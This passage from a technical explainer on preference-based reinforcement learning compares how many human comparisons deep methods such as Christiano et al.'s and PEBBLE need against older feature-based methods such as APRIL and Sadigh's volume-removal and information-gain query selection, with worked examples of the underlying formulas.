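# Feedback efficiency in deep preference learning: why neural methods need hundreds of human comparisons, and what could lower the number

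## How does an agent learn from comparisons, and what does feedback efficiency measure?

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by showing a person pairs of its behaviours and asking which is better. The agent might control a simulated robot or play a video game. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer has to write a reward function, a formula that scores every step the agent takes, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. Few people could write down the joint angles and speeds that make a good backflip, for example, though most can recognise one. Preference-based methods use the person's comparisons instead of a hand-written formula.

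According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), two groups independently introduced the setting in 2011. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled it up to deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, and developers of large language models later adopted the approach. Human answers are the scarce resource. Methods with small hand-made models learned simple tasks from a few dozen answers, while deep methods usually need hundreds or thousands.

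### States, actions and returns

At each moment the agent receives a state, which describes its situation, and picks an action. For a simulated one-legged hopper, the state might list joint angles and speeds, and the action might set the torque at each joint. The agent picks actions using a policy, which assigns to each state either one action or a probability for every possible action. A trajectory is the ordered record of states and actions from a full run, and a segment is a short stretch of a trajectory.

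In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent also receives a reward at every step. The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, usually with a discount factor γ that reduces later rewards. Rewards of 1, 0 and 2 with γ = 0.9 give a return of 1 + 0 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.62. The agent is trained to find the policy with the highest expected return.

Many algorithms do this with the help of a Q-function, the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy π from then on:

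$$Q_\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h}\gamma^{h}R(s_h,a_h)\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\;a_0=a\Big]$$

A Q-value differs from the immediate reward because it also counts later rewards. Crouching may earn the hopper no immediate reward, but its Q-value is high if a jump follows. Because a Q-function adds up rewards, it goes out of date whenever the reward function changes, which happens throughout training in preference learning.

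### The training loop

The design of Christiano and colleagues has two learned parts, a policy and a reward model. The reward model is a neural network that takes in what the agent observed and did at one step and outputs a predicted reward. Training then goes round a loop:

1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the program records the trajectories.
2. The program cuts out pairs of segments and shows them to a person as two clips, each one to two seconds long. The person picks the better clip, marks the two as equal, or declines to compare them, in which case the program discards the pair.
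3. The program adjusts the reward model to fit all the answers so far.
4. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy towards higher predicted reward, and the new policy produces the next trajectories.

These steps run at the same time, so the agent keeps practising while the person makes each comparison. The person judges less than 1% of what the agent does, and the reward model scores the rest. Having a person judge everything would be impractical, because deep reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of experience.

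Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all the human comparisons at the start of training, and it worked poorly. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that the early clips never contained, so the reward model must be trained on comparisons of those too. A reward model trained only on early behaviour captured only part of the goal. On the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

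Many later systems also keep a replay buffer, a store of past transitions and trajectories that the agent continues to learn from. A transition is a single step, consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The algorithms that Christiano and colleagues used learn only from fresh experience. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) switched to an algorithm that reuses old experience, and they recalculated every stored reward each time the reward model changed. The clips that the person compares also come from the stored trajectories.

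### From an answer to a reward

A person's answer is just "left" or "right", and the reward model has to output numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Write $R_1$ and $R_2$ for the total predicted reward of the two segments, summed over their steps. The model assumes that a person prefers the first segment with probability

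$$P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}$$

Chess players know the same idea from Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' points gives the chance that one beats the other.

Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the answers people gave come out as probable. The standard measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss, summed over all comparisons:

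$$\text{loss}=-\big[\mu_1\log P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)+\mu_2\log P(\sigma^2\succ\sigma^1)\big]$$

Here $(\mu_1,\mu_2)$ is (1, 0) if the person chose the first segment, (0, 1) if the second, and (½, ½) for a tie.

Suppose the reward model gives one segment a total of 3 and the other a total of 2. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. The loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31 if the person does prefer the first, and −log 0.27 = 1.31 if they prefer the second. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap $R_1-R_2$ is $P-\mu_1$, so the expected answer widens the gap with strength 0.27, and the surprising one narrows it with strength 0.73. The choice of question matters because an answer that the model already predicts with near certainty changes almost nothing.

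The formula depends only on the difference between the totals. Totals of 103 and 102 give the same 0.73, so for segments of equal length, adding a constant to the reward of every step would not change the predictions. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the predicted rewards to have zero mean and a constant spread before training the policy on them. The formula also doesn't identify which step in a segment was responsible for the preference. The network has to learn this by finding step rewards that fit many comparisons at once.

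When the gap is large, the logistic curve underestimates how often people press the wrong button. With a gap of 10, it puts the chance of the "wrong" answer at about 1 in 22,000. Christiano and colleagues allowed for slips by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time. This lowers the 0.73 in the example to 0.71 and caps all predictions at 0.95.

They also trained several reward models, usually three, each on a different random resample of the answers. The agent's reward is the average of their normalised outputs. The spread of their predictions, called ensemble disagreement, roughly indicates what the reward model has yet to learn. If three models predict preference probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for one pair, and all predict 0.5 for another, the average is 0.5 for both pairs. The predictions for the first pair conflict, so an answer would show which of them is wrong. For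 the second pair, all three models predict that either option is equally likely to be preferred, and another answer may only confirm this.

### Simulated teachers and the measure of efficiency

Testing such a system with people is slow, and if the goal exists only in someone's head, nobody can compute how well the agent meets it. Researchers therefore mostly use a simulated teacher, a program that answers comparisons using a known reward function that the agent never sees. The simplest version adds up the true reward of each segment and picks the segment with the larger total. The experimenter can then score the finished agent on the same true reward.

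*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for these methods, introduced less perfect scripted teachers. One chooses at random with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula, after multiplying the totals by a rationality constant β. For totals of 3 and 2, it prefers the higher-scoring clip with probability 0.73 when β = 1, 0.99 when β = 5, and 0.5 when β = 0. Others err on 10% of questions, give more weight to the end of a clip, skip pairs in which neither clip shows anything worthwhile, or declare near-equal clips a tie. However, *Preference Transformer* (2023) found that scripted teachers do not match real people exactly and can mislead an evaluation.

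Feedback efficiency is how well an agent performs for a given feedback budget, the number of comparisons the method may request during training. B-Pref measures performance as a normalised return, the agent's average true return divided by that of an agent trained directly on the true reward. An agent that earns 800 where the directly trained one earns 1,000 scores 0.8. Repeating the experiment with different budgets gives a curve, and one method is more feedback-efficient than another at budgets where its curve is higher. The score can exceed 1. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments on simulated robots, agents trained on learned rewards slightly outperformed agents trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward was also high for behaviour that usually leads up to success.

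B-Pref tuned every algorithm's settings separately for each task, but the budget for the final run does not count the simulated answers used in tuning. A simulated teacher can give these answers without human effort, but a person teaching a new task would have to supply them or accept settings chosen for a different task.

### Comparisons, minutes and environment steps

Papers on deep preference learning often claim "efficiency" without specifying which of three quantities has fallen: the number of comparisons a person answers, the minutes the person spends answering them, or the number of environment steps the agent practices for. An agent's performance for a given number of steps is its environment-sample efficiency.

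The number of comparisons and the human time they take can change by very different amounts. Christiano and colleagues gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work by Riad Akrour and colleagues, yet used less than ten times as much human time, because the earlier work had people judge whole trajectories. Christiano's contractors took three to five seconds over the average question, and a whole experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours. A method can also reduce the number of questions without saving time. The reward model learned more per clip from longer clips but less per frame, and beyond a certain length the time to judge a clip grew in proportion to its length. Similarly, *Beyond Labels* (2026) found that when crowdworkers had to select from a set of words, their response time grew roughly linearly with the size of the set.

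Environment steps are usually much easier to obtain than either. Christiano and colleagues used about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play, or about 3,000 frames per comparison, to teach an agent to keep level with other cars in the racing game Enduro. Generating the frames required only a computer. The difference would be smaller on a physical robot, where practice takes real time and wears out parts.

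Feedback efficiency and environment-sample efficiency affect each other. In *PEBBLE*, Lee and colleagues argue that poor environment-sample efficiency leads to poor feedback efficiency, since an agent that learns slowly needs many samples, and with them many questions, before it shows any progress. But a designer can also use more samples to ask fewer questions, or the reverse. In *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) describe "greedy" methods that fully optimise a policy against the current estimate of the person's wishes before asking the next question. These methods need few questions but many trajectories, often because they optimise against an early estimate that is badly wrong. "Interleaved" methods stop the optimisation early and ask sooner.

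How much the number of comparisons matters depends on who is answering. Christiano and colleagues estimated that training on one Atari game cost about $25 in computing and about $36 in labour for 5,000 answers, at the US minimum wage. They concluded that further savings in feedback were already hitting diminishing returns. That is fair for a task that any contractor can judge, but not for someone who wants a robot to tidy a kitchen the way she likes it, because she has to give every answer herself. The simulator can run overnight without her, but 5,000 answers would take her around five hours, compared with about three minutes for fifty.

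Feedback efficiency is ultimately about how much of the teacher's time the agent needs. The number of comparisons is a good proxy for that time as long as the form of the question stays fixed, because a rater needs some minimum time to take in even a very short clip. Experiments with a simulated teacher can report only the number of comparisons, since no person spends time answering. In *PEBBLE*, Lee and colleagues did the teaching themselves and reported both measures. Custom behaviours such as waving a leg took 50 to 200 comparisons of one-second clips and at most an hour of human time.

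### Choosing clips and making them

A method can get more from each question at two points in the loop. One is query selection, which chooses the pairs to show from behaviour that has already been recorded. Christiano and colleagues drew about ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and kept those with the highest ensemble disagreement. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same principle to single decisions. After each episode, the agent requests feedback only on the state-action pairs it is most uncertain about.

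In active query generation, the agent, or a simulation of it, does something because a question about it would be informative, even if the behaviour is useless for the task. One early method that Wirth and colleagues describe draws two policies from those still compatible with the answers so far, runs both, and considers the resulting pair of trajectories as a question.

The difference between selecting and generating clips is clearest when the recorded behaviour is poor. If the hopper has never left the ground, no selection rule can find a pair of clips that shows whether the person likes backflips. Generation could produce such a pair, but it would require more environment steps or depend on the accuracy of a learned simulation. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the choice as a new form of the exploration-exploitation dilemma, in which the agent can visit states that look good now or states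 that may be bad but would reveal more about the reward. They note that most work uses whatever trajectories training produces.

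## How large is the gap between deep methods and earlier ones?

Riad Akrour, a researcher at the French institute Inria, says in *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback* (2024) that current deep methods need 500 or more human answers. He puts this at orders of magnitude more than older methods that generate their own questions. He helped to invent some of those older methods. He gave the figure in a talk about crop management, where an agent would advise a farmer on when to plant, water and fertilise. The best advice depends on what that farmer cares about, and Akrour thought 500 answers was probably too many to ask for.

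Akrour ran no new experiment for this comparison but cites the 2017 survey he co-wrote with Wirth and colleagues. The table below lists counts from the survey and from individual papers. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) tested one of the older methods in the table on two small problems. The most recent budgets come from *STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training deep networks with little feedback.

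| Source | Task | Comparisons | What the teacher compared | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wirth and colleagues | Textbook control problems | 5–40 | Mostly whole trajectories | Simulated |
| Akrour and colleagues | Driving a car up a hill; dosing a cancer drug | "A couple of dozen" | Whole trajectories | Simulated |
| Wirth and colleagues | Judging chess positions | 2.12 million | Positions | Experts' notes on old games |
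| Christiano and colleagues | Eight simulated-robot tasks | 700 each | 1.5-second clips | People |
| Christiano and colleagues | The same eight tasks | 350, 700 or 1,400 each | 1.5-second clips | Simulated |
| Christiano and colleagues | Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | 1.7-second clips | People |
| Christiano and colleagues | Hopper doing backflips | 900 | 1.5-second clips | The researchers |
| Lee and colleagues (*PEBBLE*) | Custom behaviours such as waving a leg | 50–200 | One-second clips | The researchers |
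| Bai and colleagues | Running; pressing a button; opening a window | 100 each | Clips | Simulated |
| Bai and colleagues | Walking on two legs | 200 | Clips | Simulated |
| Bai and colleagues | Walking on four legs | 1,000 | Clips | Simulated |
| Bai and colleagues | Sweeping an object into a hole | 4,000 | Clips | Simulated |
| Bai and colleagues | Hopping, learned from recorded behaviour | 500 | Clips | People |

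### Earlier methods on small problems

Wirth and colleagues report that typical state-of-the-art methods needed 5 to 40 preferences to find an optimal policy on textbook control problems. In one, a car too weak to climb a hill directly has to rock back and forth to build up speed. Others involve swinging a pendulum upright or keeping a bicycle from falling over. The preferences usually came from programs that compared the true returns of the trajectories.

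In APRIL, the agent shows one new trajectory per round, and the teacher says whether it beats the best one so far. Akrour and colleagues tested this on the car problem and on a simulated cancer treatment, in which the agent sets the drug dose over twelve months. In both, the teacher was a program. It preferred the car that reached the hilltop sooner or got closer to it, and the treatment that ended with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity. Averaged over 101 runs, the agent needed 15 rounds to match inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's demonstration of the task.

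These problems were tiny. The state was just two numbers, which were position and speed for the car and tumour size and toxicity for the patient. The reward model that Christiano and colleagues used for Atari took in 28,224 pixel values at every step. APRIL's policy was a neural network, but it had only one hidden layer, with 37 adjustable weights for the car and 397 for the treatment. Its simulated teacher also never made a mistake, whereas a person probably would.

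The "few dozen answers" reported in the older literature came mostly from programs, and counts from real people are less certain. In one study that Wirth and colleagues review, researchers used people's judgements of handovers to teach a robot arm to hand someone a bottle. Performance levelled off after 80 policy updates, but Wirth and colleagues could not establish how many preferences that took. In another study, users re-ranked five robot motions at a time, and the researchers measured the results after 20 rounds of feedback. If picking the best of five counts as four comparisons, 20 rounds make 80, though the survey describes the exact number as unclear here too.

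A small model doesn't guarantee a small number of answers, either. The chess program in the table scored positions using just 15 hand-chosen features, yet its best results took 2.12 million preferences. The researchers derived these from the symbols that annotators add to published games, such as the mark for a decisive advantage, instead of asking people directly. Other non-deep methods compare policies directly and need new answers for every new pair of policies, so they also need many answers. Akrour limits his claim that few answers are enough to non-deep methods with active query generation. Wirth and colleagues don't limit their range of 5 to 40 in this way, so it can't show how much of the reduction came from generating questions.

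### What Christiano and colleagues needed

Christiano and colleagues collected 700 human comparisons for each of eight simulated-robot tasks. Contractors answered on six tasks, and one of the researchers answered on the other two to save time. They also trained agents on 350, 700 and 1,400 simulated answers. With 700 simulated answers, agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning, which uses the true reward, on all eight tasks, although their training was less stable. With 1,400, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward.

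Depending on the task, human answers ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones (700 human answers were about as useful as 350 simulated ones) to equally efficient. The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot, where human answers were clearly better. Contractors were instructed to prioritize standing upright, which guided the agent's learning more effectively than the small bonus for staying upright in the task's own reward function. Since the contractors were answering a better question than the simulated teacher, Ant is weak evidence that people are better at answering the same question.

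The Atari games needed far more feedback, with 5,500 human comparisons each. On most of the seven games, human answers worked as well as the same number of simulated answers or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated answers. Christiano and colleagues suggest that human feedback may have fallen short because contractors made mistakes, were inconsistent with each other, and worked at an uneven pace, which could bunch their answers around a narrow range of situations.

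In Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid of blocks, the agent never learned to beat the first level from human answers, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, an agent trained on human answers did better than one trained on the game's own score. An agent that plays at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely earns points to learn from. The contractors tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, which gave the agent something to learn from much earlier.

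The paper is inconsistent about how many simulated answers the Atari agents received. It first lists 350, 700 and 1,400, the same numbers as for the robots, but then describes results with 3,300. The larger number fits the finding that human answers often worked only as well as 40% fewer simulated ones, since 60% of the 5,500 human answers is 3,300. With 3,300 simulated answers, agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on Pong and BeamRider. On Breakout and Space Invaders they improved substantially but did not reach the level of ordinary reinforcement learning.

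Each human result comes from a single run, while the simulated results are averages over five runs for the robot tasks and three for Atari. Reinforcement learning varies a lot from run to run, so small differences between the human and simulated results on any one task may be due to chance.

### Budgets since then

More recent deep methods have worked with fewer than 500 answers on some tasks. In *PEBBLE*, Lee and colleagues taught custom movements with 50 to 200. Bai and colleagues used 100 on three of their six tasks with a simulated teacher, and 4,000 on the hardest. A figure of 500 is a reasonable middle for this 40-fold range but a poor estimate for any particular task.

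A feedback budget may be smaller than a method needs to do well. Bai and colleagues deliberately chose budgets too small for preference learning to be expected to match an agent that receives the true reward. Their normalised scores, averaged over three movement tasks and three tasks for a robot arm, were:

| Method | Movement tasks | Robot-arm tasks |
|---|---|---|
| *PEBBLE* | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| STAR | 0.88 | 1.00 |

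STAR, which stops the reward model and the policy from becoming overconfident on limited data, matched an agent trained on the true reward on the robot-arm tasks, with budgets of 100, 100 and 4,000 answers. PEBBLE was far behind with the same budgets. Whether deep methods need 500 or more answers therefore depends on the method, the score that counts as working, and the teacher. A simulated teacher that ranks every pair correctly is about as favourable as a teacher can be.

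Bai and colleagues used real human answers in a different setting, where the agent learns from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour and never practises. On one hopping task, STAR scored 85 with 500 human comparisons, while a standard method that had the true reward scored 83. This is encouraging, but the recordings supplied the hopping behaviour. In the usual training loop, the agent has to discover how to hop before anyone can judge it, and that is a large part of the problem.

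Some newer work collects ratings instead of comparisons. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) ask people to rate one trajectory at a time, for example as bad, neutral or good. They object that a comparison conveys only one bit of information and doesn't reveal whether both options are terrible. Ratings are hard to convert into an equivalent number of comparisons. If a person sorts 100 trajectories evenly into three classes, the ratings put about 3,300 pairs in order. But a choice among three classes carries at most 1.6 bits, so the 100 ratings carry no more information than about 160 yes-or-no answers. The figure of 2.12 million chess preferences calls for the same caution, because one annotated position can be paired with many others.

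### From comparisons to minutes

The contractors averaged three to five seconds per answer, so 700 comparisons take 35 to 58 minutes. Christiano and colleagues gave the 900 answers for the backflip themselves in less than an hour, or under four seconds each. The Atari games took up to five hours for 5,500 answers, or at most a little over three seconds each.

The gap is smaller when measured in human time. If Christiano and colleagues used a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's early work in less than ten times the human time, judging one of the earlier whole trajectories must have taken more than ten times as long as judging a clip, or at least 30 to 50 seconds. Two dozen trajectories would then take at least 12 to 20 minutes. So 700 clips are about 29 times as many comparisons as two dozen trajectories, but they take less than three times as long to judge.

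I would not rely on the factor of three. In APRIL, one of the two early works that Christiano and colleagues had in mind, a program gave all the answers, so there was no human time to measure. Someone who has repeatedly watched a car fail to climb a hill may need less than 30 seconds to judge another attempt.

It is reasonable to spend an hour making comparisons for a task that someone teaches once, but five hours is much less reasonable. Christiano and colleagues collected that much feedback by dividing the work among several contractors. Akrour objects that dividing the work defeats the purpose of personalisation.

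### The tasks were different

The size of the gap depends on which counts in the table are compared. Akrour's 500 answers are 12.5 times the top of the older range and 100 times the bottom. The 100 answers that taught a simulated arm to open a window are only 2.5 times the top, while the 5,500 for an Atari game are 1,100 times the bottom. Many of these pairs differ by orders of magnitude, but the tasks changed along with the methods. According to Christiano and colleagues, Akrour's early work used hand-coded features and dealt with small discrete problems and continuous ones with four degrees of freedom. Their own robots had dozens of degrees of freedom, and their Atari agents had no hand-coded features.

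The closest thing to a shared task is balancing a pole on a cart, the simplest of Christiano and colleagues' eight robot tasks. They included it because it was about as complex as the tasks in earlier work. But they gave it the same comparison budgets as the other tasks, so the smallest number they tried was 350. They also used a quarter of the comparisons on clips of an untrained agent moving at random. With a budget of 700, that is 175 answers before learning properly starts, more than four times the highest number in the older range. The experiment shows that 350 to 1,400 answers can teach a deep network to balance a pole, but not whether 40 would have been enough.

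Some of the 700 answers may also have been needed only because the reward model was more flexible than the robot tasks required. The true rewards in those tasks were at most quadratic functions of the measurements the agent received. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they could have used a simpler reward learner if they had cared only about these tasks. They used a neural network so that the same system could also learn things like backflips. A small model with the right quadratic features might have learned the robot rewards from far fewer comparisons, but they did not test one.

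Wirth and colleagues found that even when two papers used the same task, differences in noise, features and permitted actions usually made their results impossible to compare directly. None of the experiments in the table gave a deep method and an older one the same task, the same teacher and the same target score. The experiments suggest that deep methods have typically used far more answers than older ones, but they don't establish how many more a deep network needs to learn the same thing.

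## How did earlier methods manage with a few dozen answers?

Earlier methods managed with a few dozen answers largely because they had little to learn. A designer, or a simple clustering program, reduced each trajectory to a list of features, such as a car's average speed and its smallest distance from other cars. The methods then assumed that how much a person liked a trajectory was a weighted sum of those features, so they only had to learn the weights. They also chose each question carefully, and some did a lot of computation between questions.

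### How an answer narrows the weights

Write $\psi(\tau)$ for the features of a trajectory τ, and $w$ for the weights. The person's utility, her overall liking for the trajectory, is

$$U(\tau)=w\cdot\psi(\tau)=w_1\psi_1(\tau)+\dots+w_d\psi_d(\tau)$$

The agent doesn't know the weights $w$, but each answer narrows them down. If the person prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$, then $w\cdot(\psi(\tau_1)-\psi(\tau_2))$ must be positive, which rules out all the weights on one side of a hyperplane. The weights that agree with every answer so far make up the version space.

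Suppose a passenger likes both speed and a wide gap to other cars, and the agent needs to learn how she trades them off. She prefers a ride two units faster to one with a gap one unit wider, so she values a unit of gap at less than two units of speed. She then prefers a gap one unit wider to a ride one unit faster, so she values a unit of gap at more than one unit of speed. These two answers place the exchange rate between 1 and 2 units of speed per unit of gap. Asking her to choose between three extra units of speed and two extra units of gap would halve that range.

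Halving is the best that a yes-or-no answer can guarantee. If a question splits the version space unevenly, the answer may turn out to be the one that removes only the smaller part. This gives a simple count of how many answers a linear method needs. Fixing one weight to within a hundredth of its range means singling out one interval in 100, which takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 halvings. For *d* weights and precision *e* there are $(1/e)^d$ little boxes to tell apart, so the number of answers is about

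$$N\approx d\,\log_2(1/e)$$

With 4 weights and a precision of 0.01, that is 27 answers. With 100 weights, it is 665. Extra precision adds few answers, since fixing the 4 weights to a precision of 0.001 takes only 40, but the total grows in proportion to the number of features.

The count of 27 answers assumes that every question splits the space exactly in half and that the teacher never makes a mistake. If she answers wrongly 10% of the time, each answer carries at most 0.53 bits, and the count rises to about 50. However, comparisons reveal only the ratios between weights, because doubling all the weights changes no preference. Four weights have three independent ratios, which lowers the original count from 27 to 20.

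An agent may also need much less than full knowledge of the weights to find a good policy. If it has 1,000 candidate policies, ten ideal answers are enough to identify the best one, however many features there are. Refining a weight further is pointless once every value still possible leads to the same behaviour.

### APRIL

APRIL, whose results on two small control problems appeared in the table of budgets, searches for good behaviour without determining the weights precisely. Akrour and colleagues described each policy both by the connection strengths in the small neural network that ran it and by what the agent did. They learned the utility from the second description because connection strengths are a poor guide to what a person will like. A tiny change in one of them can make a robot turn left at an obstacle instead of right.

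1. The program sorts the agent's sensor and motor readings into clusters as they come in, and describes each trajectory by the share of time spent in each cluster. A failed attempt at the hill might be 70% "valley floor, slow" and 30% "lower slope, rolling back". When a new behaviour creates a new cluster, all earlier trajectories get a zero for it. Nobody has to design the features.
2. The program considers the version space of weights that fit the answers so far.
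3. An evolutionary search makes random changes to the policy's network, runs the altered policies, and keeps those that score best on a measure called the expected utility of selection.
4. The teacher compares a trajectory from the winning policy with the best one so far, and the loop starts again.

The simplest choice in the third step would be the policy that scores highest under one best-fitting set of weights. But the fitting procedure gives zero weight to any cluster that no past trajectory has visited, so the search would have no reason to try anything new. The expected utility of selection averages over the whole version space. If τ\* is the best trajectory so far, the score of a new trajectory τ is

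$$\text{EUS}(\tau)=\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[\max(w\cdot\psi(\tau),\;w\cdot\psi(\tau^*))\big]$$

This is the average value of whichever of the two trajectories the teacher would keep. Wirth and colleagues write it as the chance that the new trajectory wins times its expected utility if it wins, plus the chance that it loses times the expected utility of the old one.

Suppose the best trajectory so far is worth 5 under all the remaining weights. A variation worth 5.2 under all of them scores 5.2. A variation worth 6 under half of the weights and 4 under the other half scores 5.5, because the teacher would keep the old trajectory when the new one is worse. A risky trajectory worth 12 under a tenth of the weights and 0 under the rest scores 5.7. The risky trajectory scores highest because the measure favours questions that may turn up something good, even though a question that split the weights in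 half would have taught the agent more about them.

Averaging over the version space exactly is impractical when there are many clusters, so Akrour and colleagues used two shortcuts. They supposed first that the teacher preferred the new trajectory, added that imaginary answer to the real ones, and fitted a single set of weights $w^+$ to stand for that whole part of the version space. They did the same for the opposite answer to get $w^-$. They then estimated the size of each part from how easily the weights fitted. If $F$ is the quantity that the fitting procedure minimises, a large $F$ means the answers leave little room, so each part counts in proportion to $1/F$:

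$$\text{AEUS}(\tau)=\frac{w^+\cdot\psi(\tau)}{F(w^+)}+\frac{w^-\cdot\psi(\tau^*)}{F(w^-)}$$

For policies with random outcomes, they averaged this over several runs. In the cancer problem, each candidate policy was scored on 11 simulated patients.

APRIL matched inverse reinforcement learning after 15 rounds on both the cancer and car problems. The expert's demonstration helped inverse reinforcement learning more on the cancer problem, where the method found the best policy on its second attempt, probably because the expert's trajectory spent much of its time in the ideal state of no tumour and no toxicity. On the car problem it took seven attempts on average, because each run stopped at the hilltop and so the goal itself never appeared among the features. CMA-ES, a general-purpose optimiser, did not match the other two methods on either problem within the rounds tested.

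Fifteen answers can't have determined the weights. Akrour and colleagues note that the answers were always few compared with the number of clusters. Even with only 20 clusters, 15 answers would have meant less than one halving per weight. They also say that they wanted a competent policy and that an accurate utility was only a means to it. So APRIL's low count is due less to a small number of features than the counting argument suggests, and more to the easy problems and the search for promising trajectories.

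### Volume removal and information gain

A group around Dorsa Sadigh at Stanford developed another line of methods, mainly for cars and robot arms, that does try to learn the weights. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) chose each question to remove as much of the space of possible weights as possible, so the method is called volume removal. It generates the trajectories for each question instead of picking them from a stored set.

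The method keeps a probability for every possible set of weights and lowers it when an answer disagrees, which leaves room for mistakes. If the Bradley-Terry model gives the observed answer a chance of 0.73 under one set of weights and 0.27 under another, the first keeps 73% of its probability and the second 27%, before the program rescales everything to add up to one. The probability lost is the volume removed. The question that should remove the most is

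$$Q^*=\arg\max_Q\;\mathbb{E}_q\,\mathbb{E}_w\big[1-P(q\mid Q,w)\big]$$

where *q* is the person's answer. For a pair of trajectories, let *p* be the chance that she picks the first, averaged over all the weights still in play. The expression then becomes $1-p^2-(1-p)^2$, which is largest when *p* is one half. The method looks for questions whose answer it can't predict.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues pointed out a flaw in this rule two years later, in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019). If the robot shows the same trajectory twice, the person has to guess, so *p* is exactly one half and the question gets the highest possible score, even though the answer teaches the robot nothing. They argue that volume removal had worked in practice because the optimisers that searched for questions tended to get stuck at a good question before reaching the useless, highest-scoring one.

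Near-identical trajectories cause the same problem. If a robot's ideal speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second, the question that splits the range in half might compare 4.9 with 5.1. A perfect observer could answer it, but a person watching a robot arm would probably see no difference.

Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume removal with information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights. They write it as a difference between two entropies, where entropy *H* measures in bits how unpredictable an answer is:

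$$\text{gain}(Q)=H(q\mid Q)-\mathbb{E}_w\big[H(q\mid w,Q)\big]$$

The first term is high when the robot can't predict the answer. The second is high when the person would hesitate even though she knows what she wants. A good question has a high first term and a low second one.

Suppose three equally likely sets of weights predict a preference for the first trajectory with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The average probability is 0.5, so the first term is 1 bit. The second term is the average of 0.47, 1 and 0.47 bits, or 0.65 bits, so the gain is 0.35 bits. If all three sets of weights predict 0.5, as they do for identical trajectories, both terms are 1 bit and the gain is zero. Volume removal gives both questions the same score.

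Information gain also provides a rule for when to stop. The designer assigns each question a penalty, for example based on the time it takes to answer, and the robot stops asking when no remaining question would provide enough information to outweigh its penalty.

The mathematical guarantees for both methods are weaker than they first appeared. Both methods are greedy, meaning they pick the best next question without planning the ones after it. According to *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), volume removal has some theoretical guarantees because the problem is submodular, which roughly means that a question removes less when more questions have come before it. In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues claimed a similar guarantee for information gain. By their formula, three times as many greedy questions would yield at least 95% as much information as the best possible sequence.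 Bıyık, Losey and colleagues withdrew that claim in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (2021) because the proof doesn't hold when each question depends on earlier answers. They added that the bound for volume removal is little indication of how well the robot learns.

### A user study with 15 questions

The 2021 article also reports tests of the two methods with people. Fifteen people answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses an object into baskets. Twelve people answered questions about a real robot arm that had to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding an obstacle. Each participant answered 30 questions per task, 15 from each method, in random order and without knowing which method had produced each question.

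People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks, and the differences were statistically significant. For the car and the tossing robot, they were also significantly less likely to say they couldn't tell the two options apart. After those two tasks, the researchers showed each person one trajectory built from each set of learned weights. On average, people thought the information-gain trajectory matched their preferences better.

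These tasks had only three or four features each. The car's features were its distance from the centre of the lane, its speed, its heading and its smallest distance from other vehicles. By the counting argument, 15 perfect answers could at best narrow each of four weights to about 7% of its range. That was evidently precise enough for people to see a difference between the results, though the study doesn't show how close either result came to what they wanted.

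A demonstration can replace some of the questions. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, call preference learning "very inefficient" because it tries to learn a complicated function from yes-or-no answers. In the 2021 article, Bıyık and colleagues measured how many questions a demonstration saves, using simulated people and volume-removal questions. With one demonstration and 10 questions, the robot estimated the weights as well as it did with no demonstration and 30 questions in the driving task, 35 in a moon-landing task and 20 in the arm task. The figures of 30 and 35 need some caution, since the same article describes runs of 25 questions, but they give a rough idea of how many questions were needed for three or four features.

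In the arm task, three demonstrations gave worse results than one, probably because good demonstrations were harder to produce there and the poor ones moved the robot's first estimate away from the true weights.

### Rewards that aren't linear

A weighted sum can't represent every preference. Someone may want a car to go faster up to a point and then no faster, but a single weight on speed can only reward going faster or going slower. The designer can add "distance from 50 km/h" as a feature, but only if she already knows that 50 is the right number.

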